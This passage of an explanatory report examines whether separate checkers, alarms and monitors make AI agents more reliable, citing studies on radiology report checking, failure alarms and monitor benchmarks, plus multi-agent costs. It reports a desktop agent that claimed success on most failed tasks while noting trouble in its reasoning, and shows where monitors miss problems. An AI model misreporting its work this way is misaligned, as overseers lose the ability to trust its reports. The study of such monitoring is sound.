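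The team is also a weak test of separation, because the coordinator still had to choose both the activity and the errands. And PM-Bench doesn't grade the activity, so its scores wouldn't reflect any benefit there.

### A second reader

A checker that reads finished work doesn't have to decide when to act. Lecture slides from UT Austin give several reasons to start such a checker with a fresh context. One is that a checker that did not choose a design can criticise it without contradicting itself. Another is that old tool logs no longer compete for attention.

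Shin tested a second reader on 24 of the radiology scenarios. GPT-4o mini wrote a detailed report on the lung nodule but never mentioned the life-threatening finding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received the report and the original description, with instructions to flag any critical finding the report had left out. It flagged the missing finding in all 24.

To test for false alarms, Shin also ran the checker on 24 similar cases with no dangerous finding. It raised a false alert in three, which gives a specificity of 88 percent. None of the three alerts reported a nonexistent emergency. One flagged the follow-up recommended for the nodule as questionable, and the other two flagged reassuring details missing from the report.

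That rate could still be a burden in practice. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scans contain a dangerous finding. If the checker did as well as in the experiment, it would catch all 10 but also raise about 124 false alerts on the other 990.

The experiment also does not show that a separate process was necessary. The checker was a different model with a different instruction. The instruction alone might have been enough, because GPT-4o mini mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time when Shin asked it for all significant findings. To isolate the effect of separation, an experimenter could ask GPT-4o mini the checker's question twice, once in the original conversation and once in a new one.

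### An alarm outside the agent

A checker matters most when an agent's own reports are unreliable. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent on 361 desktop computer tasks. The agent fully solved 290 and failed 71. In 64 of the failures it ended by claiming success, and in 61 of those it mentioned no obstacle. In six others it ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped it in the last. The agent had an action for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls.

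The agent's claims of success therefore gave almost no information about whether it had solved a task. It solved 80.3 percent of all tasks and 80.7 percent of those on which it claimed success. Yet it often noted in its reasoning that it was having trouble. In one failed run it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles", and later reported that it was done.

One result suggests that a separate stage can help. Before the work began, the same model only checked whether each task was possible. It refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones. But the working agent never received those 20, so we don't know whether it would have given up on them.

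Kumar and colleagues concluded that oversight can't depend on an agent to recognise and report its own failure. They built an alarm that reads the record of the run without changing the agent's prompt or calling a language model, so it gives the agent no extra duty. At each step, the alarm combines six signs of trouble into a warning score. These include unusually long output and phrases such as "different approach". It then updates a running total:

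new total = max(0, old total + warning score − 0.5)

Warning scores of 0.3, 1.5 and 2.0 would give totals of 0, 1.0 and 2.5. One odd step has little effect on the total, but persistent trouble raises it. Kumar and colleagues set the threshold from successful runs, so that no more than 10 percent of them should trigger the alarm.

At that setting, the alarm caught 42.3 percent of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and went off in 6.6 percent of successful runs. In a stricter test on runs not used to set it up, it caught 41 percent of failures, while a simple step limit caught 34 percent. It worked best when the agent struggled for a long time across several programs, catching 61 percent of those failures. It caught none of the failures on document and media-player tasks, where most failed runs ended quickly and without obvious trouble. In one document task, the agent carried out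 a mistaken plan smoothly, so there was no sign of trouble for the alarm to detect.

An alarm is useful only if something can then fix the problem. When Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the failed tasks with a more sensitive alarm, Claude Opus 5 stepped in on 38, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. The same number succeeded when Claude Opus 5 planned all 70 from the start, though about 13 of the successes in each case could have come from trying again. In a separate calculation, stopping runs at the alarm would have cut output tokens by 28 percent but lowered the share of tasks solved from 80 to 72 percent.

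### Monitors make mistakes on their own

An alarm based on outward signs can't show whether a decision was sensible, so developers may want a language model to read the work. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this when it is their only job. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each. In two parts, the monitor compares a program with its written requirements and looks for unstated choices or altered behaviour. In the third, it reads a real coding session, cut off just before the user objected to something, and tries to identify the decision the user needed to check.

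Sun and colleagues also asked three models whether a session contained any such decision, using 50 sessions that did and 50 that did not. The models read either the raw log or a version that grouped related evidence together:

| Monitor | Raw log: detected | Raw log: false alarms | Grouped: detected | Grouped: false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
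| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

With the raw log, all three models were only slightly more likely to raise an alarm when there was something to report than when there wasn't. They did better at comparing programs with requirements. For instance, they detected 64 to 76 percent of unstated choices from the raw material, with false alarms in 22 to 28 percent of cases.

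The models made most of their errors despite having the relevant information. Sun and colleagues found that when the models had to identify the decision from grouped evidence, they failed on 55 to 59 of the 100 sessions, even though their input included the relevant events every time. Length may have made the task harder. From raw logs, the models cited a relevant piece of evidence in 67 percent of the shortest third of sessions and 42 percent of the longest third, although longer sessions may also be more complicated.

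S can therefore be low for monitoring. Moving the duty to a separate process can't raise it, though organising the evidence better sometimes can. A reviewer without clear standards has the same problem. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that a verifier told only to check whether work is good will approve whatever it receives.

### What dividing the work costs

Developers often use subagents to keep the main agent's context short. Zivtech's *The Economics of Claude Code* gives the example of a subagent that reads 200 files and returns a 2,000-token summary, which keeps about 150,000 tokens out of the main agent's context. The subagent still has to read the files, so total token use doesn't fall.

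Giving the second duty to a separate process often raises the cost. *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (Coleman, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, because agents duplicate context, send each other messages and summarise results before handing them over. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) found a smaller increase in a system that explains health check-ups. Using several agents doubled the cost per question, from about 1 cent to 2, but the delay rose by only 31 percent, from 14.7 to 19.2 seconds, because some agents ran at the same time.

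Dividing the work can even save time. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a team of small agents answered in 7.9 seconds on average, while a single agent of the same size took 21.8. The single agent had to reread its whole history at every turn, whereas the team's prompts stayed short.

A second process adds its own reasoning tokens, so any gain in reliability may come from the extra tokens rather than from the separation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents do better than multi-agent systems on questions with several linked steps when both get the same number of reasoning tokens. A fair test of separation would hold that number constant.

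Lost information is harder to measure. Anthropic describes a code review in which one subagent finds a flaw in how users log in, and the flaw matters to another subagent assessing the program's overall design. The coordinator has to notice the connection and pass the finding on. After several such handoffs, important details often disappear.

Supervising subagents can also become a second duty for the main agent. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) describes a coding session with four subagents. Three of them finished in about 12 minutes, when working in turn would have taken roughly 25. But when the main agent checked on their progress, it twice loaded a subagent's full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, into its context, where the text stayed for the rest of the session. This is one developer's experience, and Garg had no exact token counts.

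Two of the subagents were also working on the same part of the program, so each had to learn the same code first. Garg now recommends keeping tasks together when they require the same knowledge. A domain effect would be a reason to separate similar tasks, but separating them also duplicates the most work because they share the most background.
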